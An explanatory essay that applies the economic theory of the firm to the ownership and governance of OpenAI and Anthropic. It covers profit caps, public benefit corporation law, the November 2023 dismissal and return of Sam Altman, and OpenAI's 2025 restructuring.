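# Who owns and controls AI labs: the theory of the firm applied to OpenAI and Anthropic

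## Who should own a firm, and why AI labs are a hard case

The theory of the firm is the branch of economics that studies why firms exist, where one firm ends and another begins, and who owns them. It starts from the observation that contracting with other people has costs, and it treats ownership as one way to lower them. Investors own most large companies, but farmers own many of the companies that market their crops, tenants own some apartment buildings, and partners own law firms. Most American hospitals are nonprofits, which have no owners.

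OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies that build some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, have departed from ordinary investor ownership. Their founders worried that a business run for its shareholders would develop a dangerous technology carelessly. OpenAI's founders put a nonprofit's board in charge, and Anthropic's gave trustees with no financial stake the power to elect directors. Whether such arrangements can work depends partly on what people lose when they deal with a lab they do not own, and on what it would take for them to own it.

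### Contracts, hold-up and residual control

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the British economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when a manufacturer could in principle buy each part and each hour of work on the market. His answer was that using the market is costly, because people must find out what others charge, bargain with them and draw up a contract for each exchange. A firm replaces many of these contracts with a single lasting one, in which an employee agrees to follow a manager's directions within certain limits. Directing employees is also costly, because managers make more mistakes as the firm grows. A firm therefore expands until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as making that transaction on the market.

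Oliver Williamson, an American economist, later explained that market transactions go wrong when they involve specialised assets, which are worth much more inside one relationship than outside it. A supplier planning a factory to make parts for a single car maker can still choose among buyers. Once the factory is built, the car maker can demand a lower price, and the supplier has no better buyer. Economists call this hold-up, which means using another party's dependence on a relationship to extract better terms after that party has committed itself. A complete contract would prevent it, but nobody can foresee everything that may happen over twenty years. A supplier that expects hold-up builds a less specialised factory or none, and both sides lose. Common ownership removes this conflict. The same reasoning applies to an AI lab that has fitted its systems to one cloud company's computers.

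Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart in 1986, and Hart and John Moore in 1990, worked out what ownership changes when contracts have gaps. They defined ownership by residual control, the right to decide whatever contracts and law leave open. Suppose an engineer can make an effort that costs 6 and adds 10 to what a machine earns, but can bargain over the gain only afterwards. If someone else owns the machine and the two split the 10 equally, the engineer gets 5, less than the effort cost, and so does not make it. If the engineer owns the machine and could get 6 from the effort without the other party's help, the two split only the remaining 4. The engineer then gets 8 and makes the effort. But the engineer's ownership weakens the other party's incentive in the same way, so ownership should go to whoever's investment matters more. Residual control matters a great deal in an AI lab because the people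 who write its founding documents cannot list the systems that their successors will have to decide whether to release.

### Hansmann's rule

Henry Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, asked which group of people should own a whole firm, rather than a single asset. He set out his theory in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996) and restated it in a handbook chapter, *Ownership and Organizational Form* (2006). He calls everyone who deals with a firm as an investor, worker, supplier or customer a patron. Ownership consists of the right to control the firm and the right to its remaining profit, and one class of patrons almost always holds both. Because investors supply capital, Hansmann describes the ordinary company, which they own, as a sort of "capital cooperative".

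Patrons who do not own the firm bear a cost of contracting, which is what they lose by dealing with it as outsiders. They can lose out because the firm has a monopoly, knows things its customers cannot check, or can exploit patrons who have committed themselves to it. Bank of America created the Visa card and licensed it to other banks. Those banks came to fear that they depended too heavily on a rival, and their resistance limited the network's growth until Bank of America sold it to them. Life insurance customers faced a similar problem because they paid premiums for decades, and an investor-owned insurer could gamble with the money or pay it out as dividends. In the United States, only insurers owned by their policyholders managed to sell whole-life policies before the states began to regulate reserves in the mid-nineteenth century.

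Investor ownership has the same explanation. A long-term lender to a company risks that the managers will gamble with the money or hand it to the owners. Regulators can supervise an insurer's portfolio but have never found a workable way to do the same for an industrial firm, so investors protect themselves by becoming the owners.

Ownership also brings burdens, since owners must monitor managers, bear risk and reach decisions together. Hansmann infers from the forms of ownership that survive that reaching decisions together is the heaviest of these. Farm cooperatives often handle a single crop so that all members want the same thing, even though handling several would be safer. Shareholders agree more easily than most groups because they share an interest in returns. Monitoring seems to matter less, since scattered shareholders and policyholders own large firms despite monitoring managers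 poorly. On this evidence, ownership protects a vulnerable group mainly by keeping anyone else from owning the firm, and only secondarily through the control the group itself exercises.

The efficient owner is the class *j* for which this total is lowest:

**O(j) + Σ C(i, j), summed over every class i other than j**

O(j) is the cost of ownership when class *j* owns the firm. C(i, j) is the cost of contracting that class *i* bears when class *j* owns the firm, because that cost depends partly on who the owner is.

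These figures are invented, and for simplicity each group's cost of contracting stays the same whichever other group owns the lab. If they didn't own the lab, investors would lose 30, employees 20 and the public 60. Owning it would cost investors 10, employees 35 and the public 90. The public's figure is the highest because millions of people with different wishes can hardly run a company together. A nonprofit has no owners, but governing it would still cost 25. It would cut the public's loss from 60 to 10.

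| Who owns the lab | Ownership or governance | Investors | Employees | Public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | 10 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 90 |
| Employees | 35 | 30 | 0 | 60 | 125 |
| The public | 90 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 140 |
| Nobody (nonprofit) | 25 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 85 |
| Nobody, with heavy capital needs | 25 | 60 | 20 | 10 | 115 |

Of the three possible owners, investors have the lowest total cost, at 90, although the public has the most to lose. The nonprofit's total is lower still, at 85. The lab then needs far more computing power and must raise the money from investors who will have no control over it. Their cost of contracting doubles from 30 to 60, which raises the nonprofit's total to 115. The total under investor ownership stays at 90, because investors who own the lab need no protection from it. The nonprofit has the lower total only while the investors' cost of contracting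 is below 35.

Strictly, the public does not belong in this table, and including it extends Hansmann's theory. Someone who loses savings when a stranger uses an AI model in a cyberattack may never have dealt with the lab. Hansmann argues in the 1996 book, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *The ownership of firms* (2018), that giving ownership to someone who is not a patron wastes the chance to use it to lower the costs of transacting. The 2006 chapter discusses accident victims only in a footnote, where Hansmann suggests that limited liability towards them is arguably inefficient and survives because potential victims cannot organise against it.

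The extension also removes the original theory's reassurance that competition will favour efficient forms. Hansmann expects this where ownership is easy to reassign, because patrons bear the costs and can move to a less costly arrangement. But nobody negotiating over the lab's ownership bears the public's cost of 60. Excluding the public's costs, and with capital needs at their original level, investor ownership costs 30 and the nonprofit 75. The market would therefore choose investor ownership even when the nonprofit is better for everyone overall, and a lab will have the structure that costs the negotiating parties more only if its founders insist on it or the law requires it.

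### Nonprofits and contract failure

Hansmann's account of nonprofits begins with patrons who are easily exploited but too scattered to own the firm themselves. Someone who gives money to Oxfam for famine relief cannot see whether the food arrived. An owner could keep the money, and donors who expected this would not give. Hansmann called this problem contract failure, meaning that the buyer cannot judge what the firm supplies or hold it to its promise. The remedy is the nondistribution constraint, which bars a nonprofit from paying its surplus to those who control it. A nonprofit may still earn a surplus, but its managers have less reason to cheat when they cannot keep it. They also have less reason to work hard, so Hansmann relies on pride, professional standards and attachment to the organisation's goals to motivate them.

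This explanation fits AI labs poorly. A company that pays for a model to write software can see whether the software runs, and can try a rival's model if it does not. Some qualities are harder to check, such as how the lab handles private data, but the typical business customer can judge what it is buying more as a furniture buyer can than as a family choosing a nursing home can. Donors reward Oxfam for being a nonprofit by giving to it, but a lab's customers have less reason to reward nonprofit status because they gain little from the assurance it provides. The gravest possible losses fall on outsiders, who are not customers and so cannot influence the lab by withholding purchases.

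The nondistribution constraint also addresses only the motive of personal profit. The head of a nonprofit lab may want to be first or famous, or may believe that a rival would do worse. A lab could also satisfy the constraint by spending all its surplus on better service for its customers, and still endanger everyone else. Protecting outsiders requires a stated purpose that covers them, and people with the power and knowledge to enforce it.

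Contract failure does explain why a lab funded by donations, as OpenAI was after its founding in 2015, would be a nonprofit, because donors to open-ended research cannot tell what their own money added. This reason weakens as paying customers and investors replace donors. Hansmann describes a similar change in American savings banks, many of which began as nonprofits because depositors could not trust an owner with their savings. Regulation and deposit insurance later made the nonprofit form unnecessary, though it persisted. AI regulation could have the same effect. In the invented example, if law cut the public's cost from 60 to 30, the total cost of investor ownership would be 60. With the original capital needs, the nonprofit's total would be at least 75, even if it protected the public perfectly.

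### Purpose in place of shareholders

Cathy Hwang and Dorothy Lund, in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (2025), accept contract failure as a partial explanation but think it leaves too much out. Foundations control the brewer Carlsberg, the furniture company IKEA and the car-parts maker Mahle, whose products buyers can judge for themselves. Hwang and Lund ask why such businesses do well without shareholders in charge to discipline their managers. They argue that a purpose other than profit can serve the same function. Managers can use it to settle trade-offs, and employees can hold their leaders to it. It also attracts people who will work hard for lower pay, provided they believe that their effort serves the mission and will not end up as dividends. A nonprofit can more easily convince them of this because it cannot distribute its profits.

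There is evidence that firms without shareholder control can be well run. Hansmann cites a 2004 study of Denmark, where companies controlled by foundations made up half the value of the stock exchange and performed about as well as investor-owned ones. Hwang and Lund's account of the role of purpose relies on research such as a study of nearly 500,000 people in 429 firms, which linked a clear sense of purpose to better accounting and stock market results. These findings suggest that the governance cost in the example need not be large. They don't change the public's column, because a lab could do well on all these measures and still harm outsiders.

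Hwang and Lund also say that a purpose must be specific enough to guide people, a condition AI labs may struggle to meet. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a board could cite it to justify releasing a model early or never releasing it. Employees can give such a mission a more specific meaning, and Hwang and Lund cite the November 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI as an example. But staff who hold equity have reason to defend the company's growth as well as its mission, and Hwang and Lund grant that enforcement by employees can itself be a drawback.

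The theory is less encouraging about raising capital. Hwang and Lund recommend the pure nonprofit for businesses that can fund themselves with donations and debt. Firms with heavy research costs usually need equity, so they choose a blended form that allows shareholders but limits their control. Hwang and Lund warn that even shareholders with few rights can disrupt the firm's mission.

Gad Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026), explains why OpenAI and Anthropic chose unusual ownership structures and doubts that these structures protect the public. Most startups arrange their ownership to attract money and talent on good terms. The two labs wanted to shield decisions about AI from pressure to raise shareholder value, so they gave control rights to outsiders without a financial stake and adopted legal forms with more flexible duties. OpenAI also added a profit cap, which limits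 what an investor may receive.

Weiss's main objection is that formal control doesn't give the outsiders full control, because whoever supplies the money, computing power or technical knowledge can press them to give way. Even a conscientious board may yield if the company would otherwise fail. This is Williamson's hold-up problem applied to the boardroom. The outsiders may also be worse than the founders at recognising a danger, because they know less about the product.

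Weiss thinks profit caps don't constrain many of the investors who matter. A large technology company may invest in a lab to get early access to its models or to create a market for its own services, and a cap on dividends limits neither benefit. Weiss adds that capped investors have less to gain from the future, so they are less willing to wait for precautions to pay off. But a cap also makes reckless bets less attractive. Which effect is larger depends on whether investors expect caution to raise the company's value or hold it back.

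Finally, an unusual structure may drive away the capital and staff that a careful lab needs. Weiss bases these objections on theory and the practice of startup finance, and two labs provide little data to test them. Still, in the example, the objections can change which form of ownership is better. With the original capital needs, the nonprofit is better than investor ownership only if it reduces the public's loss to less than 15. If outsiders with weak leverage reduce that loss only from 60 to 30, its total is 105 and investor ownership is better.

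### The public benefit corporation

Both labs have used the public benefit corporation (PBC), a legal form between the ordinary company and the nonprofit. In Delaware, where most American startups incorporate, a PBC is a for-profit company that names at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. These rules are still current, because the state's 2026 amendments changed three sections elsewhere in the corporation law (Richards, Layton & Finger, *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law*, 2026).

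The duty is loose. Directors satisfy it if their decision is informed and disinterested and some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Owning stock does not by itself count as a conflict of interest. A PBC has no nondistribution constraint, and the legal form does not cap what its investors may earn.

At least every two years, the company must give its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards the board has chosen for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The company does not have to publish the statement or use an outside certifier unless its certificate of incorporation or bylaws require it.

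Only stockholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares may sue to enforce the balancing requirement. For a listed company, the threshold is 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Listing a private company worth $100 billion would therefore cut the required stake from $2 billion to $2 million, but still only stockholders could sue. Under the Delaware Code, directors owe a person no duty merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit, and this leaves enforcement to stockholders, whose financial interest conflicts with that benefit.

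Weiss thinks the public benefit corporation (PBC) form adds little, because directors of ordinary Delaware companies can already put safety first if they can plausibly connect it to long-term value, and courts rarely second-guess them. PBC status does give directors a stronger justification for decisions that cost shareholders money, but it doesn't change who elects them. Danone, the French food company, had adopted the French equivalent of PBC status, limited any one shareholder's votes to 6% and given long-standing holders double votes. In 2021, an activist hedge fund with a small stake still campaigned against its chief executive, Emmanuel Faber, accusing him of neglecting returns. Faber stepped down, and Hwang and Lund recount that his successor emphasized profit.

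## OpenAI's profit cap and the board crisis of November 2023

Danone's shareholders could vote out its directors, but OpenAI began with no shareholders, and its directors chose their own successors. In December 2015, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and several other technology investors announced OpenAI as a nonprofit research lab. They intended to fund it with $1 billion over time and promised to make its results free for anyone to use. Altman said then that the lab had no duty to shareholders and could do whatever its leaders thought best (Fan and Nguyen 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*).

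Donations soon fell short of what the lab wanted to spend. Musk fell out with Altman and another founder, Greg Brockman, over control and fundraising, and left the board in February 2018. In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that it had decided to grow much faster than planned and would need billions of dollars for computing and staff. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft and other backers would not donate such sums because they wanted a financial return. A nonprofit cannot sell shares in itself, so OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. It asked them to invest billions without gaining control, in exchange for a limited share of the profits.

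### The 2019 design

The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which took over most of the staff and research. The subsidiary's first duty was to the OpenAI Charter, the lab's published statement of principles, and every investor and employee signed an agreement that this duty came before their own financial stake. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the subsidiary, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including any decision to pay investors.

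OpenAI warned investors in its investment documents that they could lose everything and would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Fried and Reiter conclude in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) that OpenAI's directors appear to have had no obligation except to carry out the nonprofit's mission. Unlike the directors of a public benefit corporation, they could disregard returns altogether.

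Investors also accepted a profit cap, which OpenAI set at 100 times the investment for the first round. Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, as TechCrunch explained when OpenAI announced the plan. If that investment earned $5 billion, the remaining $4 billion would go to those further down the order of payments.

OpenAI expected later caps to be lower and negotiated them with each investor. Altman said in 2021 that they had fallen to single digits, according to the blog post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. Microsoft's caps became public through a lawsuit in which Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable purpose. The table applies each of Microsoft's caps to a $10 million investment, using figures from Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an online summary of the court filings.

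| Investment | Cap | Most that $10 million could return |
|---|---|---|
| First-round investors, 2019 | 100 times | $1 billion |
| Microsoft's $1 billion, 2019 | 20 times | $200 million |
| Microsoft's $2 billion, 2021 | 6 times | $60 million |
| Microsoft's $10 billion, 2023 | 6 times, rising 20% a year from 2025 | $60 million at first |

Microsoft's caps add up to $92 billion before any yearly increase. GeekWire reported from the trial that a Microsoft memo of January 2023 projected the same total, and that the yearly increase could roughly double it within four years. Earlier estimates were much higher. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, applied the 100-times cap to Microsoft's $13 billion and got $1.3 trillion.

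The order of payments mattered as much as the multiples. Early investors and employees came first, followed by Microsoft, according to Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model*. The nonprofit came last and would receive whatever remained after everyone else had reached their caps. Ithildin's dossier puts the total claims ahead of the nonprofit at more than $250 billion. The largest known claim, capped at $150 billion, belonged to the company that held employees' interests.

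Until payments reached that total, every extra dollar of profit would go to investors and employees. The cap therefore did little to reduce their interest in OpenAI's growth, although it would have given the nonprofit a very large sum if the company became extraordinarily profitable. The yearly increase in Microsoft's cap raised the total further. It also eased one of Weiss's worries, that capped investors lose by waiting for precautions, because an investor whose cap grows by 20% a year has less reason to hurry.

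### What Microsoft supplied and what it could control

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by early 2023, and Fan and Nguyen report that a significant part of it was cloud computing instead of cash. Microsoft had also discounted OpenAI's computing early in the partnership, according to Quartz (2026). In return, Microsoft received its share of profits, an exclusive licence to the language model GPT-3, and exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing. OpenAI promised that licences for artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, would benefit the nonprofit and humanity instead of investors.

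Fried and Reiter describe Microsoft as the owner of 49% of the operating company. Fan and Nguyen say it had a right to up to half of OpenAI's returns until it had recovered part of its investment. On either description, Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board and no right to choose its members. But OpenAI depended heavily on Microsoft, and Altman once told an interviewer that losing access to its servers would effectively paralyse the lab, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*.

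### Altman's removal and return

In November 2023 the nonprofit had six directors: Altman, the chief executive; Brockman, the chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Fried and Reiter use press reports to reconstruct what followed.

At noon on Friday 17 November, the board, without Brockman, told Altman in a video call that it was dismissing him as chief executive and director. The board said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that it had lost confidence in him. It named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Brockman resigned. Microsoft, which had learned of the decision only minutes before the public, said it remained committed to OpenAI and looked forward to working with the new leadership.

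By Saturday, Microsoft and other investors were pressing the board to bring Altman back, and OpenAI's senior managers were negotiating for his return. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One of them replied that "the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission".

On Sunday, the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff in a memo that removing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead its new AI research team and assured OpenAI's employees that it had jobs for all of them.

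On Monday 20 November, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who had taken part in Altman's removal and now publicly regretted it.

The employees also had money at stake. According to the Harvard chapter, investors who had been preparing to buy some of their shares began to pull out during the crisis and considered valuing the company's equity at zero. In February 2024, the venture capital firm Thrive Capital completed a purchase of employee shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Ignoring any new shares issued in between, a holding worth $1 million at the earlier price was by then worth about $2.8 million.

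The board gave in on 22 November and reinstated Altman as chief executive, though he did not rejoin the board until March 2024. D'Angelo remained a director, while Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, replaced the others. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings but gave it up in July 2024 as competition regulators examined the partnership. Microsoft still had no legal right to choose directors, but *Microsoft CEO defends investment in OpenAI as not muddying nonprofit mission* (Swift, 2026) reports that Musk's lawyer aggressively questioned Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, about helping Altman pick candidates.

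### Why the board removed Altman

The board's statement on Altman's dismissal concerned his honesty. The directors learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened, according to later reporting that Fried and Reiter cite, and former directors testified in Musk's lawsuit that Altman had misled them (Gioino 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Many reports at the time described a clash between directors who feared AI and a chief executive in a hurry to sell it. There was some basis for this, since Altman had reportedly clashed with Toner over her research paper, which criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. Toner said afterwards that the aim had been to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission.

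In March 2024, OpenAI's new board published a summary of an outside review by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm found that trust between Altman and the previous board had broken down, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused his dismissal. It concluded that the previous board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

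None of these sources is neutral. The former directors were defending their decision, and the review appeared after Altman had won back his job. Still, the accounts agree that the directors no longer trusted what he told them, and none identifies a particular dangerous product as the cause. The two motives are also hard to separate, because outside directors learn most of what they know about a lab from its chief executive. A board that cannot rely on that information cannot protect the mission, even when no product is yet dangerous.

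### Staff and Microsoft as sources of power

The board held full legal residual control. No contract specified when it should dismiss a chief executive, and no investor could overrule it. But its control was over OpenAI's code, models, name and contracts. In Hart and Moore's theory, such control gives power only over people who depend on those assets for their work.

Microsoft's offer removed much of that dependence. Microsoft had the computers, licences to OpenAI's technology and the money to pay salaries, so the staff could expect to continue similar work there, which made their threat to leave believable. If they had left, the directors would still have controlled OpenAI but could have done little with it.

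Accounts differ on how hard Microsoft pushed. Fried and Reiter cite reports of considerable private pressure, while Nadella denied at the trial that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement, according to Shopifreaks' *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella testifies in Musk v. Altman trial*. The American Bazaar reported that Nadella also testified that he had feared employees would leave en masse, which would have hurt both companies. Whether or not he demanded anything, the job offer protected Microsoft against that loss and strengthened the employees' position against the board.

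*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* builds a general argument on this episode. It borrows the term "amoral drift" from Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who described how public companies lose their social commitments. For example, a bidder might offer a high price for a company and plan to raise profits by polluting. A shareholder who dislikes pollution may sell anyway, because one small holding will not decide the outcome. The directors know this, so they pollute first to keep the share price up and the bidder away. Hart and Zingales's remedies shift power from ordinary shareholders to the board or a controlling shareholder.

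OpenAI had already done that, but the Harvard chapter argues that it had guarded against the wrong people. According to the chapter, the main threat came from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who hold a large stake in future profits and whom the company cannot easily replace. An employee who earns only a salary has reason to prefer a stable company, but valuable shares give that employee a reason to favour riskier and more profitable plans. A young company has little cash and pays for scarce talent and computing partly with equity, so it cannot easily avoid creating superstakeholders.

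The chapter considers giving staff more shares if the company meets safety goals. But safety is hard to measure, and shares that vest in three years do little to deter staff from causing harms that appear after ten years. The chapter also considers bonds that investors need not be repaid if the company keeps to its mission, and cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon it. Either could raise cash to pay staff and suppliers without giving them equity, but few investors would buy enough of these securities to meet an AI lab's needs. The chapter concludes that society should not leave serious AI risks to private arrangements.

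The employees' $150 billion cap and the interrupted share sale fit this explanation well but do not prove it, and the chapter presents its account of the crisis as speculation. Employees may have signed out of loyalty to Altman, alarm at an unexplained dismissal or a belief that the mission needed him. Anyone who left for Microsoft might also have given up a valuable stake in OpenAI, although that was less of a deterrent once investors were considering valuing the stake at zero.

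### The Ben & Jerry's comparison

The main concern in this chapter is that mission-minded directors will give way too easily. Fried and Reiter worry that they may also do too much. They study "guardians", self-appointed people who can override investors for the sake of a mission, and find only three companies where the mission conflicted sharply with investors' interests from the start: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

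When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors. These directors were responsible for the brand's social mission and integrity, while Unilever controlled finance and operations. The arrangement worked without public conflict for about two decades. In July 2021, the board announced over Unilever's objections that it would not renew the licence of the company selling its ice cream in Israel, because it considered those sales inconsistent with the mission. Boycotts of Unilever followed, several US states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022, Unilever arranged for the Israeli company to keep selling the ice cream there permanently.

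Fried and Reiter call this result "double trouble", because the directors hurt investors and achieved the opposite of their own goal. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the board nearly destroyed the investors' stake and Altman kept his job. Most of the directors left at once, and Sutskever and Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among the more safety-minded researchers, later left to found competing companies. Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened if people with money at risk had appointed the directors. They see Anthropic's rule allowing a large majority of shareholders to remove its guardians as a way to reduce the danger.

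The comparison is weaker for OpenAI than for Ben & Jerry's. OpenAI's investors had a narrow escape, but the evidence shows no lasting loss, and within three months Thrive was paying nearly three times the previous year's price. The claim that OpenAI became less safe rests mainly on departures, some of which might have happened anyway. The claim also depends on what the directors were trying to achieve. If they acted mainly because they distrusted Altman, his return was a defeat for them but does not show that the lab's products became more dangerous. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that motives are often hidden and take no position on whether society is better off with such guardians at OpenAI. Fried had also been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss.

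The two boards also lost in different ways. Unilever had formal control over operations at Ben & Jerry's and used it to bypass the directors. The people who defeated OpenAI's board had no formal power over it, so a rule limiting investors' rights could not have stopped them.

### A failed structure or a badly handled dismissal

The board may also have lost because the directors managed the dismissal badly. They gave Microsoft, their most important supplier, a few minutes' notice and appointed two interim chief executives in three days, the first of whom signed the letter against them. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become the next IBM* reports that Nadella testified he never got a clear reason for the decision and called the board's conduct "amateur city". WilmerHale also criticised the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry and without warning the people whose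 support they needed. The Harvard chapter allows that they may simply have misjudged the staff and Microsoft.

Microsoft's first public response gives this explanation some support. On Friday it was prepared, at least publicly, to work with Murati. If the directors had presented evidence against Altman and named a successor whom the staff accepted, Microsoft might have had no reason to change course, and the employees might have had no reason to unite. But better preparation would not have changed the interests of the investors, who were campaigning to restore Altman by the next day, or of the employees, whose shares would have been at risk under any successor whom investors trusted less.

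To prepare for Altman's dismissal, the directors would have had to consult the people most able to resist them, and the warning would have given his supporters time to organise. A board that needs the consent of the company's staff and main supplier to dismiss a chief executive has less control than its legal documents suggest, however well it prepares.

Both explanations predict what happened in November 2023, so the episode cannot show which was more important. A fairer test would be a case in which the board explained its decision and had a successor ready, but employees still held valuable shares. The crisis does show that the 2019 structure gave directors the legal right to put the mission first but not enough support to carry out an unpopular decision. It is weaker evidence about less dramatic uses of that right, such as delaying a product over a documented danger, because staff who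 would fight to keep a chief executive might accept a delay.

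## OpenAI's restructuring: shares in place of the cap

The crisis of November 2023 changed who sat on OpenAI's board but left nonprofit control and the profit cap in place. Meanwhile, the company needed more and more money for computing. Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024, and by the following January it was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $340 billion. Both figures appear in *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), an assessment of the restructuring by Not For Private Gain, a campaign of lawyers and AI policy groups that had opposed it.

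In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that the nonprofit would no longer control. In exchange, the nonprofit would receive shares, and it would fund charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI's leaders said the change was necessary to secure more investment, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. Hansmann's theory predicts such pressure when a firm needs more outside capital.

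Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to intervene, arguing that the plan was illegal and would remove the nonprofit's safeguards. Both officials supervise charities. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024 and worked with California's, Rob Bonta.

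In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, and credited the decision to talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. But ten days later, in a letter to Bonta about a petition against the restructuring, OpenAI (2025) still said that it was meeting all its legal obligations and that many of the petition's arguments would fail once the facts were fairly presented.

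OpenAI's restructuring removed the profit cap. Altman told employees that the cap had made sense when one lab seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong ones. Competition does make enormous profits less likely, but that would leave little reason to remove the cap, because investors gain from its removal only if they think OpenAI might earn enough to reach it. Microsoft's later caps, at six times its investment, were low enough for that to be plausible.

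### Who holds which right

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a signed agreement with OpenAI, sets out most of the control rights, and OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the shareholdings at closing. Not For Private Gain also describes the shareholders' power to remove directors.

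| Right | Who holds it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint OpenAI Group's directors | The Foundation alone | Lasts while it keeps its Class N shares |
| Remove directors | The Foundation; also shareholders, by a two-thirds vote | Other shareholders can remove at most a third of the board in twelve months |
| Delay or stop a model | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI has not published how it defines "safety and security" |
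| Change the mission, sell the company or weaken the Class N shares | OpenAI Group, with the Foundation's written approval | California's attorney general must receive 21 days' notice |
| Receive the remaining profit | The Foundation 26%, Microsoft about 27%, employees and other investors 47% | No cap |

The Foundation's Class N shares give it the power to appoint directors, while its claim on profit comes from a 26% stake in ordinary shares. It could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the whole board. Only the Foundation's own directors can decide to give up the Class N shares.

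Selling its shares would still weaken the Foundation's position. If each ordinary share carries one vote, the other shareholders hold 74% of the votes and need about 67% to remove a director, so holders of nine-tenths of their shares must agree. Microsoft could block a removal by abstaining. If the Foundation sold all its shares, the other shareholders would hold every vote, and two-thirds of their votes would be enough. The Foundation would appoint every replacement, so investors could remove directors but not choose their successors.

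Microsoft gained ordinary shares worth about $135 billion at the valuation used for the Foundation's stake. It gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, while OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft (Fortune, 2025). Microsoft also kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until someone verifies that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), whichever comes first. OpenAI can now make suppliers compete for its business, which reduces the risk of hold-up, but the $250 billion commitment still ties it closely to Microsoft.

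The 2019 structure excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence and reserved it for the nonprofit to govern, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell AGI at all. The Foundation now has no special authority over AGI beyond its powers over safety and the choice of directors.

### The safety committee and the overlapping boards

Unlike the directors of an ordinary PBC, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. Both attorneys general insisted on this rule. They also kept the Safety and Security Committee inside the Foundation, with power to halt a release even if it falls within the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not join OpenAI Group's board but can attend its meetings and must receive the same information as its directors.

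According to Not For Private Gain (2026), Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally requested delays to two models, delayed others by asking for more information, and met no resistance. This is some evidence that a board can delay a product more easily than it can dismiss a popular chief executive, but it is limited because OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why.

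The Foundation supervises OpenAI Group, but when the restructuring closed, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the Group's board, including Altman. OpenAI says this avoids "fragmented governance". It also means that directors who approve a commercial plan for the Group must judge the same plan for the Foundation, and that if the Foundation's directors used their power to dismiss the Group's directors, they would mostly be dismissing themselves. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

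The attorneys general required a second director to leave OpenAI Group's board within a year. By early September 2026, with less than two months left, OpenAI had not named that director. In July it had appointed two directors to both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers.

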